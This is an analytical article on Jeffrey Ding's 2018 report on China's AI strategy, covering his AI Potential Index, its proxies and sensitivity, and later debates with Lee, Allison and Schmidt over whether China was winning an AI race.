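# Jeffrey Ding's "Deciphering China's AI Dream" and the AI Potential Index

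## The report and the debate it entered

*Deciphering China's AI Dream* is a report by Jeffrey Ding on the Chinese government's strategy to lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). Ding published it at Oxford University in March 2018, eight months after the government announced that goal. He wanted to explain the strategy and who was carrying it out, and to correct what he thought were common errors about it among Western readers. He also tried to measure China's progress by building the AI Potential Index (AIPI), which scores a country's share of the world's AI capabilities from 0 to 100. China scored 17 and the United States 33.

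Ding was then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, a multidisciplinary Oxford institute that studied what it called big-picture questions about human civilization, and he wrote the report within its Governance of AI Program. He spoke fluent Mandarin and, as Shephard Media's *Deciphering China's AI militarisation* noted, had worked at the US Department of State and Hong Kong's Legislative Council. He was new to the subject, and in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019), he called the report a descriptive paper that began from "a bunch of basic questions".

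Ding drew on his own translations of Chinese policy texts, figures comparing China with other countries, and conversations with people who had consulted for Chinese companies and institutions. The translations mattered most for the account of policy, because few people writing in English about Chinese AI were reading the Chinese documents at length. The figures came largely from consultancies and market research firms, and Ding warned more than once that they were inconsistent with each other.

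### AlphaGo and the State Council plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. Go comes from China, and the result made a deep impression there. The New York Times reported in July 2017, in *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030*, that two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI called it a sort of "Sputnik moment". The comparison is with the Soviet satellite of 1957, which shocked the United States into a burst of spending on science. In May 2017 AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player who then ranked first in the world, and the authorities blocked live video of the match at the last minute. (Ding's text puts this second match in 2016, a year too early.)

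Ding added his own evidence of the effect. On Baidu, China's main search engine, searches for "artificial intelligence" rose more sharply after AlphaGo's victory than at any other time in 2016. In April of that year, Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on what the match implied for command and decision-making. The attention is well documented, but the claim that the match produced the national plan rests mainly on the two professors, whom the Times did not name. Chinese ministries had AI plans within weeks of the match, so AlphaGo probably hastened a policy that was already forming. Ding also pointed to American policy as a model, since some analysts had noticed similarities between the Chinese plan and three reports on AI from the Obama White House. He conceded that this reading might suffer from "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that other governments see events as one's own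 does.

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made the whole text available in English within two weeks. The plan has three stages, each with a goal for the technology and a target for the size of the industry. The dollar figures below are Ding's conversions.

| Year | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
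|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | RMB 150 billion ($22.5 billion) | RMB 1 trillion ($150.8 billion) |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | RMB 400 billion ($60.3 billion) | RMB 5 trillion ($754 billion) |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | RMB 1 trillion ($150.8 billion) | RMB 10 trillion ($1.5 trillion) |

Many English accounts interpreted these sums as market size. Ding argued that the better translation was "gross output", which means everything an industry sells to final users and to other industries. He understood "core" AI as general-purpose work such as basic research, chips and computer vision, and "related" industries as applications such as smart vehicles and robots, though he admitted the distinction was fuzzy.

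To judge how ambitious the first target was, Ding compared it with an estimate from the Chinese firm iiMedia Research Group, which put the industry's gross output at RMB 10 billion in 2016 and expected about RMB 15 billion in 2017. Reaching RMB 150 billion by 2020 would therefore require a tenfold rise in three years, or more than a doubling every year. The later targets require much slower growth, at a little over 20 percent a year to 2025 and about 20 percent after that. Ding said in a footnote that the tenfold figure holds only if the State Council was counting roughly what iiMedia counted. Part of the rise may instead reflect a difference in definitions, because an official plan of 2016 had already set the goal of an AI market worth "hundreds of billions" of RMB by 2018, which makes little sense from a base of 10 billion.

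Foreign coverage focused mostly on the goal for 2030. Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) carried the headline "China declares AI war with U.S.", and The Verge's *China and the US are battling* (2017) quoted a Gartner analyst who called AI "a two-horse race" and thought China's aim very realistic. Specialists who had read the plan were more guarded. In the brief *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers compared it to a list for Santa because it had many objectives but few details on how to reach them beyond spending money. He still expected the government to put real resources behind it. In the same brief, Elsa Kania thought China might eventually surpass the United States. The State Council had conceded in the plan that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. In February 2018, a few weeks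 before Ding's report came out, Triolo and Goodrich complained in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) of "numerous unfounded reports" that China had overtaken the United States.

### Four parts and four myths

Ding divided the report into context, components, capabilities and consequences. In the podcast he rephrased these as questions about where the strategy came from and how it compared with other plans, what China was doing to push AI forward, how well it was doing, and why this mattered. He paired each part with a "myth" he meant to dispel.

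The first part addressed the myth that Chinese planning for AI began with the State Council in July 2017. This is the easiest of the four myths to refute, because the earlier documents exist. A plan for emerging industries for 2016 to 2020 had listed AI sixth among 69 major tasks. In May 2016 four agencies had issued the three-year plan for AI mentioned above, as part of the "Internet Plus" campaign to bring the internet into every industry; CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* is an English translation. In February 2017 the government added "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" to its list of scientific megaprojects, a status that brings substantial funding. In June, a month before the State Council's plan, the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion fund for AI companies. Ding traced the underlying approach back to a 2006 science and technology plan,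 which had sixteen megaprojects and emphasized "indigenous innovation". The State Council's plan added a clear signal that AI had become a national priority.

The second myth, that Chinese AI policy is top-down and monolithic, takes more argument to rebut. Ding began with the rivalry between ministries. The 2016 plan had made four agencies responsible for advancing the industry: the National Development and Reform Commission (the central economic planner), the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Cyberspace Administration. The State Council's plan then called for an implementation office under the science ministry and, by Ding's reading, left out the other three. Triolo and Graham Webster, in their part of the brief by Creemers and colleagues, likewise saw the plan as the work of a waning science ministry trying to stay relevant.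 But in October 2017 the planning commission announced an AI industry alliance of more than 200 companies, and in December the industry ministry issued its own three-year action plan. When the implementation office opened, it included about fifteen agencies. Ding also cited a precedent from the drafting of the 2006 plan, when a group of prominent Chinese scientists aired their dispute with the bureaucrats in *Nature*.

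Companies and cities had their own interests in AI. In October 2017, Alibaba announced $15 billion of research spending, with AI among its priorities. The following month, the science ministry named a "national team" of four firms to lead in particular fields: Baidu in self-driving cars, Alibaba in smart cities, Tencent in medical imaging and iFlytek in voice technology. All four were established businesses, and Ding later contrasted them with the "national champions" of earlier industrial policy, which the state had built almost from scratch. Triolo and Goodrich independently reached the same view, describing the government as "riding a wave" of private development. A high-tech zone in Wuhan promised RMB 200 million a year for recruitment and innovation, and Shanghai hoped to rival Beijing as a centre of AI research.

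This is good evidence that many actors were pursuing their own ends, but weaker evidence about how much the central government could get them to do. Triolo and Goodrich also found that the city plans mostly echoed the themes of the national one. Ding reported that more than 35 technology companies had set up Communist Party committees and that regulators were discussing 1 percent stakes in the largest firms. Ministries can fight over who will carry out a goal without questioning the goal itself. Ding allowed for this when he described the central government as having "an important guiding role".

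Five years later, in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), Ding was asked whether power had since moved to the centre. He said a recent reform had given the science ministry a stronger role in guiding overall policy, which he linked to worries about dependence on foreign technology. But the reform had also taken away the ministry's control of large research grants, which could be read as handing some power back to scientists. He expected power to keep shifting in both directions. Singer and Sheehan, in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), describe a similar pattern over a longer period, with the leadership shifting between control and growth depending on how strong it believes China's technology and economy are.

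### Safety, the army and social control

In the last part of the report, Ding addressed the claim that there was little or no discussion of AI ethics and safety in China. His main counterexample was a November 2017 book by researchers from Tencent and an institute under the industry ministry. In one chapter, they reviewed the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines from a conference in California earlier that year, and called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. At the book's launch seminar, the dean of Tsinghua University's law school said people should embrace AI and not worry excessively, while the head of a Beijing institute for communication law wanted scholars to deal with the legal problems in advance. The State Council had also promised initial AI laws and ethical norms by 2025.

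Ding acknowledged evidence on the other side. Of more than 150 people at the Asilomar conference, one worked at a Chinese institution. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, three worked at Chinese institutions, all in Hong Kong. These counts measure contact with Western organisations, and Chinese researchers could well have been debating the same questions at home in Chinese. The book and the seminar are enough to disprove the claim of "little to no discussion", but they don't show that the discussion constrained anyone. In 2019 Ding said that statements of principle on such questions, both Chinese and Western, are ineffective without enforcement and money.

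Ding found more talk about military AI than actual equipment. A lieutenant general in charge of military science had said that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted", and Kania had argued that the People's Liberation Army saw AI as a "trump card". But Ding described much of the Chinese academic writing on the subject as abstract, speculative and preoccupied with American projects, and he saw no settled doctrine. The nearest-term applications, drone swarms and smarter missiles, could serve fairly limited aims such as countering American forces in the western Pacific. He put little weight on these findings because the most sensitive programmes are secret.

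Ding considered economic growth the immediate motive for China's AI effort, but the State Council had also written that AI would play an "irreplaceable" role in maintaining social stability. Shanghai was testing a system to check evidence in criminal cases, and the police were reportedly building the world's largest facial recognition database and trying out surveillance methods in Xinjiang. Ding described the planned "social credit system" as a scheme to rate every citizen's trustworthiness, but noted that it existed only in local pilots and that new privacy rules might hold it back. A year later he warned that outsiders tended to project their own fears about technology onto the system.

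### The four drivers

Underneath the account of policy lies a simple model of what AI development depends on. Ding named four inputs, or "drivers":

- Hardware: the chips that train and run AI algorithms.
- Data: the examples from which machine learning systems learn.
- Research and algorithms: the development of new methods, and the supply of people able to do it.
- The commercial AI sector: the companies that build and sell the technology, and the investment behind them.

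Ding analysed China's AI strategy by driver because it is so broad that it is hard to assess as a whole. This let him compare each policy with the input it was meant to increase and identify its drawbacks. For hardware, the state had raised more than $20 billion for a semiconductor fund and encouraged firms to buy foreign chip technology, until Washington began to block such purchases. For data, it kept foreign companies out of the market and kept Chinese data in the country, which gave domestic firms a huge protected market but prevented them from pooling data across borders. In research, a talent programme made 1,510 awards between 2009 and 2011, but studies found that the best Chinese scientists abroad mostly stayed there. In the commercial sector, public funds had put more than $1 billion into start-ups, but none of the 911 funds had yet made a successful exit, meaning a sale or share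 listing that pays investors back.

The four drivers affect one another. Better chips made larger algorithms practical, for instance, and new algorithms made better use of many chips at once. Ding acknowledged in the podcast that he had said little about the state as a customer, although provincial police forces' purchases were by then helping to shape surveillance products.

Ding was tired of vague claims about who was "ahead in AI", and the four drivers also gave him a way to measure this. He used them to challenge the remaining myth, that China was winning an AI arms race. He argued that China might define winning differently from the United States and that, by his index, its capabilities were about half of America's.

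## How the AI Potential Index was calculated

Ding calculated the AIPI from eight proxies, which are countable figures used in place of something harder to measure. Each is a country's share of a world total. The table lists all eight by driver, with the years Ding gave for seven of them.

| Driver | Proxy measure | Year | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production | 2015 | 4% | 50% |
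| Hardware | Financing of FPGA chip-makers | 2017 | 7.6% ($34.4 million) | 42.4% ($192.5 million) |
| Data | Mobile users | 2016 | 20.0% (1.4 billion) | 5.5% (416.7 million) |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts | Not given | 13.1% (39,200) | 26.2% (78,700) |
| Research and algorithms | Presentations at the AAAI conference | 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
| Commercial AI sector | Number of AI companies | 2017 | 23% | 42% |
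| Commercial AI sector | Investment in AI companies | 2012–2016 | 6.6% ($2.6 billion) | 43.4% ($17.2 billion) |
| Commercial AI sector | Equity funding of AI start-ups | 2017 | 48% | 38% |

FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays) are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs one of the field's leading research conferences.

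Ding first averaged the proxies within each driver. China's hardware score, for instance, is (4 + 7.6) / 2 = 5.8, and its commercial score is (23 + 6.6 + 48) / 3 = 25.9. He then averaged the four driver scores, in the order hardware, data, research and commercial sector:

- China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 68.5 / 4 = 17.1
- United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 130.1 / 4 = 32.5

The ratio between these scores is 0.53, hence "about half", and they round to the published 17 and 33. A score of 100 would mean that one country had complete control of AI technology, so on this measure the rest of the world held the other 50 points.

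Ding gave the drivers equal weight in what he called the first iteration of the index. He had noted that AI experts disagreed widely about which driver mattered most, so any other weights would also have needed defending. The proxies have unequal weights because some drivers have more proxies than others. Mobile users, the only proxy for data, make up a quarter of the index, while each of the three commercial proxies makes up a twelfth.

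China's average score across the drivers was about half of America's, but the gap varied widely by driver. China scored 13 percent of America's level in hardware, 45 percent in research and 63 percent in the commercial sector, while in data it scored 3.6 times as high as America.

### How much would data have to count?

Ding thought the index was most useful for testing arguments about which driver matters. He gave the example of Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, who believed that data was the "primary means of production" in AI and that China was therefore best placed to benefit from it. The AIPI can show how much more important data would have to be for China to catch up.

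Suppose data counts w times as much as each of the other three drivers. China's other scores add up to 48.5 and America's to 124.6, so the two countries are equal when

20w + 48.5 = 5.5w + 124.6

This gives 14.5w = 76.1, so w = 5.25. Data would then carry about 64 percent of the weight, compared with 25 percent in the published index, and both countries would score 18.6.

Ding wrote that data would have to be "over four times" as important as each other driver, which is correct but looser than necessary. The reason is in a footnote, where he set up the problem differently. He multiplied the data score by a factor x and divided the other scores by the same x:

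20x + 48.5/x = 5.5x + 124.6/x

The solution is x = 2.29. Data counts 2.29 times as much as before and everything else counts 2.29 times less, so the relative weight of data is 2.29 squared, or 5.25 again. Ding rounded both changes down to "more than 2" and multiplied them to get "over four".

The result doesn't refute Qi Lu, who may have thought data was five times as important as chips or researchers. It shows how much weight he has to give data, and only if the proxies are accurate, as Ding said. The threshold is very sensitive to the data proxy. If America's share of the world's data were 10 percent instead of 5.5, w would rise to 7.6, and if it were 20 percent, no weight on data could bring China level. Ding also said data might deserve less weight in future, because new algorithms might learn from simulations and need fewer ready-made examples.

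### What the proxies measured

Ding used each country's share of the world's mobile users as a proxy for its share of the world's data. He had found forecasts of China's data share, including one of 20 percent by 2020 from the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but nothing comparable for the United States. The two user shares are slightly inconsistent, because China's 1.4 billion users at 20.0 percent implies a world total of 7.0 billion, while the United States' 416.7 million at 5.5 percent implies 7.6 billion. The error is harmless, since using either total for both countries changes the final ratio by little more than 0.01.

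More importantly, a count of phone users doesn't measure the quality or variety of the data. Matt Sheehan, in MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), divided data into five dimensions: quantity, depth, quality, diversity and access. He thought China led in depth, because its apps recorded so much of people's offline lives, and in access to data from public spaces. He thought the United States led in quality and diversity. He considered population a misleading measure even of quantity, because American companies drew most of their users from abroad. Facebook had 2.3 billion users worldwide at the time, and WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, had 1.1 billion.

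Sheehan called these judgements relatively subjective and offered no way to turn them into a score. Still, they suggest that 20 to 5.5 exaggerates China's lead. Ding had recognized part of the problem in a note to his table, where he listed data quality and the data held by multinational companies as things a better index would include.

Half the hardware score comes from money raised by two FPGA firms in each country. Table 5 dates these sums to 2017, but Ding's check suggested that they covered every funding round since the companies began. The index excludes GPUs, the graphics processors that he described as the best option for training AI. Four of the top ten American chip-makers specialised in GPUs, and none of the top ten Chinese ones did. This is a strange gap in a measure of AI hardware, but it hardly affects the result because China already does so badly on general semiconductor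 production. Ding also left out supercomputers because he thought their link to AI was still speculative. The countries were almost equal in this area in June 2017, with 31.8 percent of the world's 500 fastest systems in China and 33.6 percent in the United States.

The figures for "AI experts" need the most care. They also appear in Tencent Research Institute and BOSS Zhipin's *2017全球人工智能人才白皮书* (2017), a white paper on the world's AI talent, as the number of people employed by 592 Chinese and 1,078 American AI start-ups. Many of these employees were presumably not researchers. The shares of 13.1 and 26.2 percent come from dividing the two figures by a world total of 300,000, which includes about 100,000 people in universities, although neither country's figure includes academics. This omission lowers both shares but barely changes the ratio between them.

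The index also involves some double counting. TechNode (2017) reported the same research, by Tencent and the start-up database IT Juzi, as a comparison of companies, investment and talent. Ding used the number of companies as a proxy for the commercial sector and the number of people they employed as a proxy for research, although the two numbers are bound to rise and fall together.

Other counts of AI talent produced very different figures. The Canadian company Element AI searched mainly on LinkedIn for people with doctorates who could work on AI research. It found 22,064 worldwide, of whom 9,010 (41 percent) were in the United States, according to BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration*. FactorDaily gave the Chinese figure as 413 (2 percent). LinkedIn's own broader count was about 850,000 people in the United States and 50,000 in China, according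 to another TechNode article (2017). Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot (2019), in *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, used a count of people with AI papers or patents, which came to 28,536 Americans and 18,232 Chinese.

America's lead in talent therefore ranges from 1.6 to 22 times, depending on who counts as an expert. The two largest gaps are probably too large because LinkedIn is less popular in China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later observed that there is no commonly accepted definition of an "AI expert". Ding acknowledged in a footnote that definitions varied, but he needed a single number for the index.

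The other research proxy, AAAI presentations, is better because the conference is selective, but it was out of date by 2018. China's share had risen from 12.1 percent in 2010 to 20.5 percent in 2015, and Ding warned that leaving out the next two years might misrepresent the current state of research.

A more serious omission is citation impact, which measures how often other researchers cite a country's work. Ding used it in his text to argue that China lagged in fundamental research. Castro and colleagues found that in 2016 American AI papers received 83 percent more citations than the world average, and Chinese papers 6 percent fewer. Ding may have left citation impact out of the index because his format used shares of a world total, and an average has no such total.

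### A single year of start-up funding

The commercial score contains the largest contradiction in the table. China received 6.6 percent of the world's investment in AI companies from 2012 to 2016, but 48 percent of start-up funding in 2017, which Ding reported was up from 11.3 percent in 2016. The 2017 figure makes up a twelfth of the index and provides 4 of China's 17 points.

The 48 percent came from the research firm CB Insights. Synced's *Chinese Startups Hauled In Half of 2017 Global AI Funding* (2018) described the year as a series of huge funding rounds, with much of the money going to computer vision. Another research firm, ABI, counted $4.9 billion from only 19 investments in China and $4.4 billion from 155 in the United States, as ATM Marketplace's *China edges out US in AI investment* (2018) reported. The average deal was worth about $258 million in China and $28 million in the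 United States. Castro and colleagues estimated that Chinese start-ups raised more than American ones in 2017 ($8.1 billion to $6.2 billion) but less in 2018 ($5.4 billion to $10.7 billion).

The longer-run investment figure, which came from China's Wuzhen Institute, is doubtful for another reason. Ding also cited the study by IT Juzi and Tencent, which put Chinese AI investment at $9.6 billion, or 33.18 percent of the world total, and American investment at $14.8 billion, or 51.10 percent. The period this study covered was unclear, so the two sources may not be measuring the same thing. Ding used only the Wuzhen figures in the index.

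Elsewhere in the paper, Ding judged China's commercial AI sector to be about a quarter the size of America's. In the index the figure is 63 percent, and most of the difference comes from 2017 data.

### How firm is "half"?

Ding published all his inputs, so the effect of these choices is easy to check. The calculations below are not his. Each row after the first changes only one thing about the index.

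| Change to the index | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Ding's index) | 17.1 | 32.5 | 0.53 |
| Leave out data | 16.2 | 41.5 | 0.39 |
| Leave out start-up funding in 2017 | 14.4 | 32.9 | 0.44 |
| Use Element AI's count of talent | 15.7 | 34.4 | 0.46 |
| Give the United States the same data score as China | 17.1 | 36.2 | 0.47 |
| Weight all eight proxies equally | 17.9 | 37.0 | 0.48 |
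| Leave out FPGA financing | 16.7 | 33.5 | 0.50 |
| Use the IT Juzi and Tencent investment figures | 19.3 | 33.2 | 0.58 |
| Use a geometric mean | 15.0 | 25.0 | 0.60 |
| Add supercomputers to hardware | 19.3 | 31.5 | 0.61 |

The geometric mean multiplies the four driver scores and takes the fourth root. It suits the view that the drivers depend on each other, so that plenty of data can't make up for a lack of chips. It hurts the United States more than China, because America's data score of 5.5 is lower than China's hardware score of 5.8. If the number of mobile users understates how much data American companies have, this row favors China too much.

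Changing the weights has a similar effect. Doubling the weight of hardware lowers the ratio to 0.42, and doubling the weight of data raises it to 0.65. Doubling the weight of research or the commercial sector leaves the ratio between 0.51 and 0.55.

Changing several inputs at once can move the ratio much further. Leaving out data and the 2017 funding while using Element AI's count lowers it to 0.24. Adding supercomputers and using the higher Chinese investment figure raises it to 0.67. The United States stays ahead in both cases, and would do so under any weights that didn't heavily favour data, because it leads in the other three drivers. The evidence for American leadership in 2018 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio. A range from a quarter to two-thirds, with a half near the middle, would more fairly describe what the inputs support.

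Ding called the index a "first-cut estimate" and a "rough-guess measure", wrote that the proxies were "not perfect by any means", and expected the method to need refining. These warnings cover most of the faults above, especially the missing data on quality. He also said that the specific numbers mattered less than their relative sizes and differences. That defence is weaker, because the result he put in his summary, "half", is itself a relative size.

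### A larger index from 2019

In August 2019, the Center for Data Innovation published a report by Castro and colleagues that also includes an index, based on 30 metrics. The United States scored 44.2 out of 100, China 32.3 and the European Union 23.5. China's score was 73 percent of America's, compared with 53 percent in Ding's index.

Both countries have higher scores than in the AIPI partly because Castro and colleagues divided the points among three regions and ignored the rest of the world, which raises the scores without necessarily changing the ratio. The ratio is higher mainly because they included a category that Ding didn't, business adoption of AI, in which China got 7.7 points and the United States 1.0. Castro and colleagues took the share of firms using AI from a survey, 32 percent in China and 22 percent in the United States, and multiplied it by the size of each workforce,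 so much of China's lead in this category comes from its larger population. Without this category the scores are 24.6 and 43.2, a ratio of 0.57.

Castro and colleagues also chose their weights by judgement, with 25 points for data and only 10 for hardware. If their talent and research categories are combined and the result is averaged equally with development, data and hardware, as in Ding's four drivers, the ratio is 0.55. (This is again a new calculation, and it leaves out adoption.)

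That is very close to Ding's 0.53, but the two indexes score the individual drivers differently. In hardware, China rose from 13 percent of America's score in the AIPI to 42 percent in the 2019 index, partly because Castro and colleagues counted supercomputers. China's data score fell from 3.6 times America's to 1.4 times once the index added measures such as business data, health records and mapping to the count of users. In the commercial category, which now included acquisitions and patents, China fell from 63 percent of America's score to 32 percent. These differences largely cancel out, so the larger index supports Ding's overall estimate better than it supports his scores for the individual drivers.

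## The argument that China was not winning an AI race

Ding gave three reasons for doubting that China was winning an AI arms race. By his index, China trailed the United States in every driver of AI development except data. China might also define "winning" differently. Finally, the two countries shared chips, papers and investors, so progress in one didn't have to come at the other's expense.

The comparison of drivers is the strongest part of the argument, because the American lead in three of them doesn't depend on the index's weights. Ding barely argued the point about definitions, which he asserted in one line of his summary table without ever saying what China would count as winning. Elsewhere he mentioned economic growth, national prestige and influence over technical standards as Chinese aims. A director at the Chinese company Huawei had just become chair of a new international committee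 on AI standards, after what Ding called a hotly contested process. But Ding also thought it reasonable to suppose that China saw AI "as a bilateral competition to some extent". The book by researchers from Tencent and the industry ministry's institute seems to describe an ordinary race, in which China goes from "running after" to "setting the pace".

Ding supported the claim of shared interests with figures on cross-border investment. Between 2016 and 2017, the number of Chinese-backed investments in American AI start-ups rose from 19 to 31, and the number of American-backed investments in Chinese ones rose from 5 to 20. The investment company Naspers owned a third of Tencent, and Yahoo owned 15 percent of Alibaba. China was also a major market for American AI chips.

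These ties were uneven because China depended heavily on foreign graphics processors, which Washington could withhold. Under President Biden, the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the restrictions partly to a belief that the first country to achieve artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, would gain irreversible dominance. Ding was right that both countries gained from the trade in chips, but the United States still used it as leverage.

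### The headline

In April 2018, Axios brought the index to a wider audience with an article headlined *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says*. The AIPI mostly counts things such as chips, companies and researchers, but "half as good" suggests a judgement of quality. A country with half as many researchers may still build systems that are just as good.

Axios also wrote that the United States was ahead on every metric except the volume of data. That is true of the four drivers but not of the eight proxies, since Chinese start-ups raised more money than American ones in 2017. The article included Ding's points about ethics and surveillance but left out the shared investments, the suggestion that China might define winning differently, and his warning that the index was only a first cut.

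Ding made this simplification easy by answering the race claim with the same "half" in his own summary and by telling Axios that some of the rhetoric about Chinese advances was "overblown". Someone who read only the headline would have come away thinking that America was winning the race, perhaps without knowing that Ding had doubts about calling it one.

### Lee, Allison and Schmidt

The best-known case for China came six months after Ding's report, in Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers*. Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Google's business in China, thought AI had passed from an "age of discovery" to an "age of implementation". In his view, deep learning, the method behind most of AI's recent progress, had already supplied the main breakthrough, and the remaining work was turning it into products. According to Fortune's summary (2018), this meant that engineers now needed to be competent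 rather than brilliant. That November, Fortune (2018) quoted Lee as saying that the race was about "who can implement faster and better not who can invent better".

Lee believed China had the advantage in implementation because of its hungry entrepreneurs, many good engineers, helpful government and, above all, data. He called China the "Saudi Arabia of data". In a talk covered by NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*, he predicted that China could pass the United States in business AI in as few as two years. He conceded that America had more elite researchers and was well ahead in autonomous vehicles.

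Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding replied to Lee in the magazine Foreign Affairs. *Beyond the AI Arms Race* (2018) praised his account of Chinese technology companies but disputed both of his main premises. They argued that deep learning had advanced through a series of small and medium-sized innovations that were still going on, so countries strong in basic research would keep their advantage. They also thought comparing data to oil was misleading, because a dataset is mostly useful for questions about that data. Records of what Chinese consumers read help to predict what they will read next, but may do little for military AI. Insiders also said that Tencent was struggling to combine the data held by its own departments.

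Lee's view of data differs from the one Ding had tested with the index. Lee held that data becomes decisive once a country has enough computing power and engineering talent. A weighted average can't represent such a threshold, because each extra chip or researcher always adds the same amount. So the index can't refute Lee, and the dispute is about whether the threshold exists. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, later provided some evidence that it didn't, or at least that China hadn't reached it. In his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) attributed China's lag in these models partly to a shortage of advanced chips. He also mentioned a lack of high-quality Chinese-language data, even though China had been called the Saudi Arabia of data.

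In 2020, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made a broader case in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* They called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and national security uses of AI, and expected it to overtake the United States within a decade unless America mobilized. Much of their evidence concerned products in use, such as WeChat Pay, which had 900 million Chinese users, while Apple Pay had 22 million American ones. They also noted that Chinese teams took the top five places in an international facial recognition contest in 2018, and that China was graduating 185,000 computer scientists a year, compared with 65,000 in the United States.

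This evidence doesn't directly contradict Ding's, because he had mostly counted the inputs to AI. A country with half of America's chips and researchers could still lead in facial recognition, especially if its police were eager to buy it. But some of the examples, such as mobile payments and 5G network equipment, depend on much besides AI. The investment figures are also doubtful. Allison and Schmidt wrote that Chinese start-ups received half of the venture capital invested in AI in 2018, and American firms 40%. That resembles the split Ding reported for 2017, but Castro and colleagues estimated that American start-ups raised about twice as much as Chinese ones in 2018.

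Allison and Schmidt were more careful about the future than their title suggests. They expected the United States to keep its lead in advanced semiconductors and business software for the next decade. They thought China would have the advantage if that decade was an era of implementation, and the United States would if progress came from new breakthroughs. They also worried about an unconstrained arms race, but insisted that this was a race the United States "can and must win".

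### Behind, but how fast?

Lee, Allison and Schmidt were making forecasts, which an estimate of where China stood in 2018 can't refute. Schmidt had said in 2017 that China would catch up by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030, dates that match the stages of the State Council plan. A runner who is behind but much faster may well be winning, and Ding's report contains several signs of speed:

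| Measure | Period | China's share of world total | US share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentations at the AAAI conference | 2010 to 2015 | 12.1% to 20.5% | 55.2% to 48.4% |
| 500 fastest supercomputers | 2014 to 2017 | 15.2% to 31.8% | 46.4% to 33.6% |
| Equity funding of AI start-ups | 2016 to 2017 | 11.3% to 48% | Not given for 2016; 38% in 2017 |

The gap in conference presentations fell from 43 percentage points to 28 in five years, but nearly all of the narrowing happened in 2014, and the gap widened slightly the following year. That makes the average rate, at which the gap would have closed in about 2024, a weak basis for a forecast. The jump in start-up funding is even less reliable as a trend because it owed much to a few very large deals.

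China was gaining quickly in some areas but hardly at all in semiconductors, where it was weakest. Chinese factories met less than 13 percent of the country's demand for integrated circuits, and its trade deficit in them had more than doubled since 2005. Ding expected catching up in hardware to take a long time, "if it happens at all". He suggested calculating the index for past years to project a trend, which would have been the right test of whether China was catching up, but he didn't do it. The AIPI is good evidence that China wasn't ahead, but without scores for past years it is weak evidence that China wasn't catching up.

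The index also fits badly with Ding's view that both countries could gain. Shares of a world total add up to 100, so one country's share can rise only if another's falls. If every country doubled its output of chips and research, the Chinese and American scores would stay the same. An American investment in a Chinese start-up raises China's share of funding and lowers America's, even if both sides profit. Ding needed a relative measure to answer a claim about who was winning, but this one can't capture the cooperation he described just before introducing it.

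### From one score to several comparisons

Ding gave up the single score in 2019, when he testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress. In *China's Current Capabilities, Policies, and Industrial Ecosystem in AI*, he described an "AI abstraction problem," in which people use "AI" for so many different things that a general claim about a country's AI capabilities may mean very little. He therefore made narrower comparisons of scientific inputs and outputs, layers of the industry from basic technology to finished applications, and subfields such as computer vision and language processing. He still didn't expect China to overtake the United States.

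This approach suits the evidence better because it can show that China is strong in computer vision and weak in chips, which a single average would hide. It also makes disagreements easier to locate, since much of what Allison and Schmidt cited concerns the application layer, while much of what Ding cited in 2018 concerns the layers below it. The drawback is that several comparisons are harder to summarize than a single score.

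### Diffusion

By 2023 Ding had a different objection, that most assessments of China pay too much attention to its capacity to invent and too little to its diffusion capacity, the ability to spread a technology through the whole economy. He considered diffusion especially important for general-purpose technologies such as electricity and AI, which can change many industries but only after those industries have adapted to them. The objection also applies to his own index, because the AIPI has no measure of adoption.

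Ding supported the argument with history. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he explained that the United States rose in the late nineteenth century less by inventing than by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its industries. The Soviet Union had excellent scientists after the Second World War but failed to get their advances into general use, so observers who looked mainly at its science overestimated it. Ding thought observers of China were making the same mistake.

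Ding (2023) tested this in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* by sorting indicators from the Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group. China was close to the United States in innovation but well behind in diffusion. The table adds other figures from his testimony that year.

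| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average world ranking for innovation (2020) | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average world ranking for diffusion (2020) | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| World ranking for access to and use of information technology (2017 report) | 83rd | 16th |
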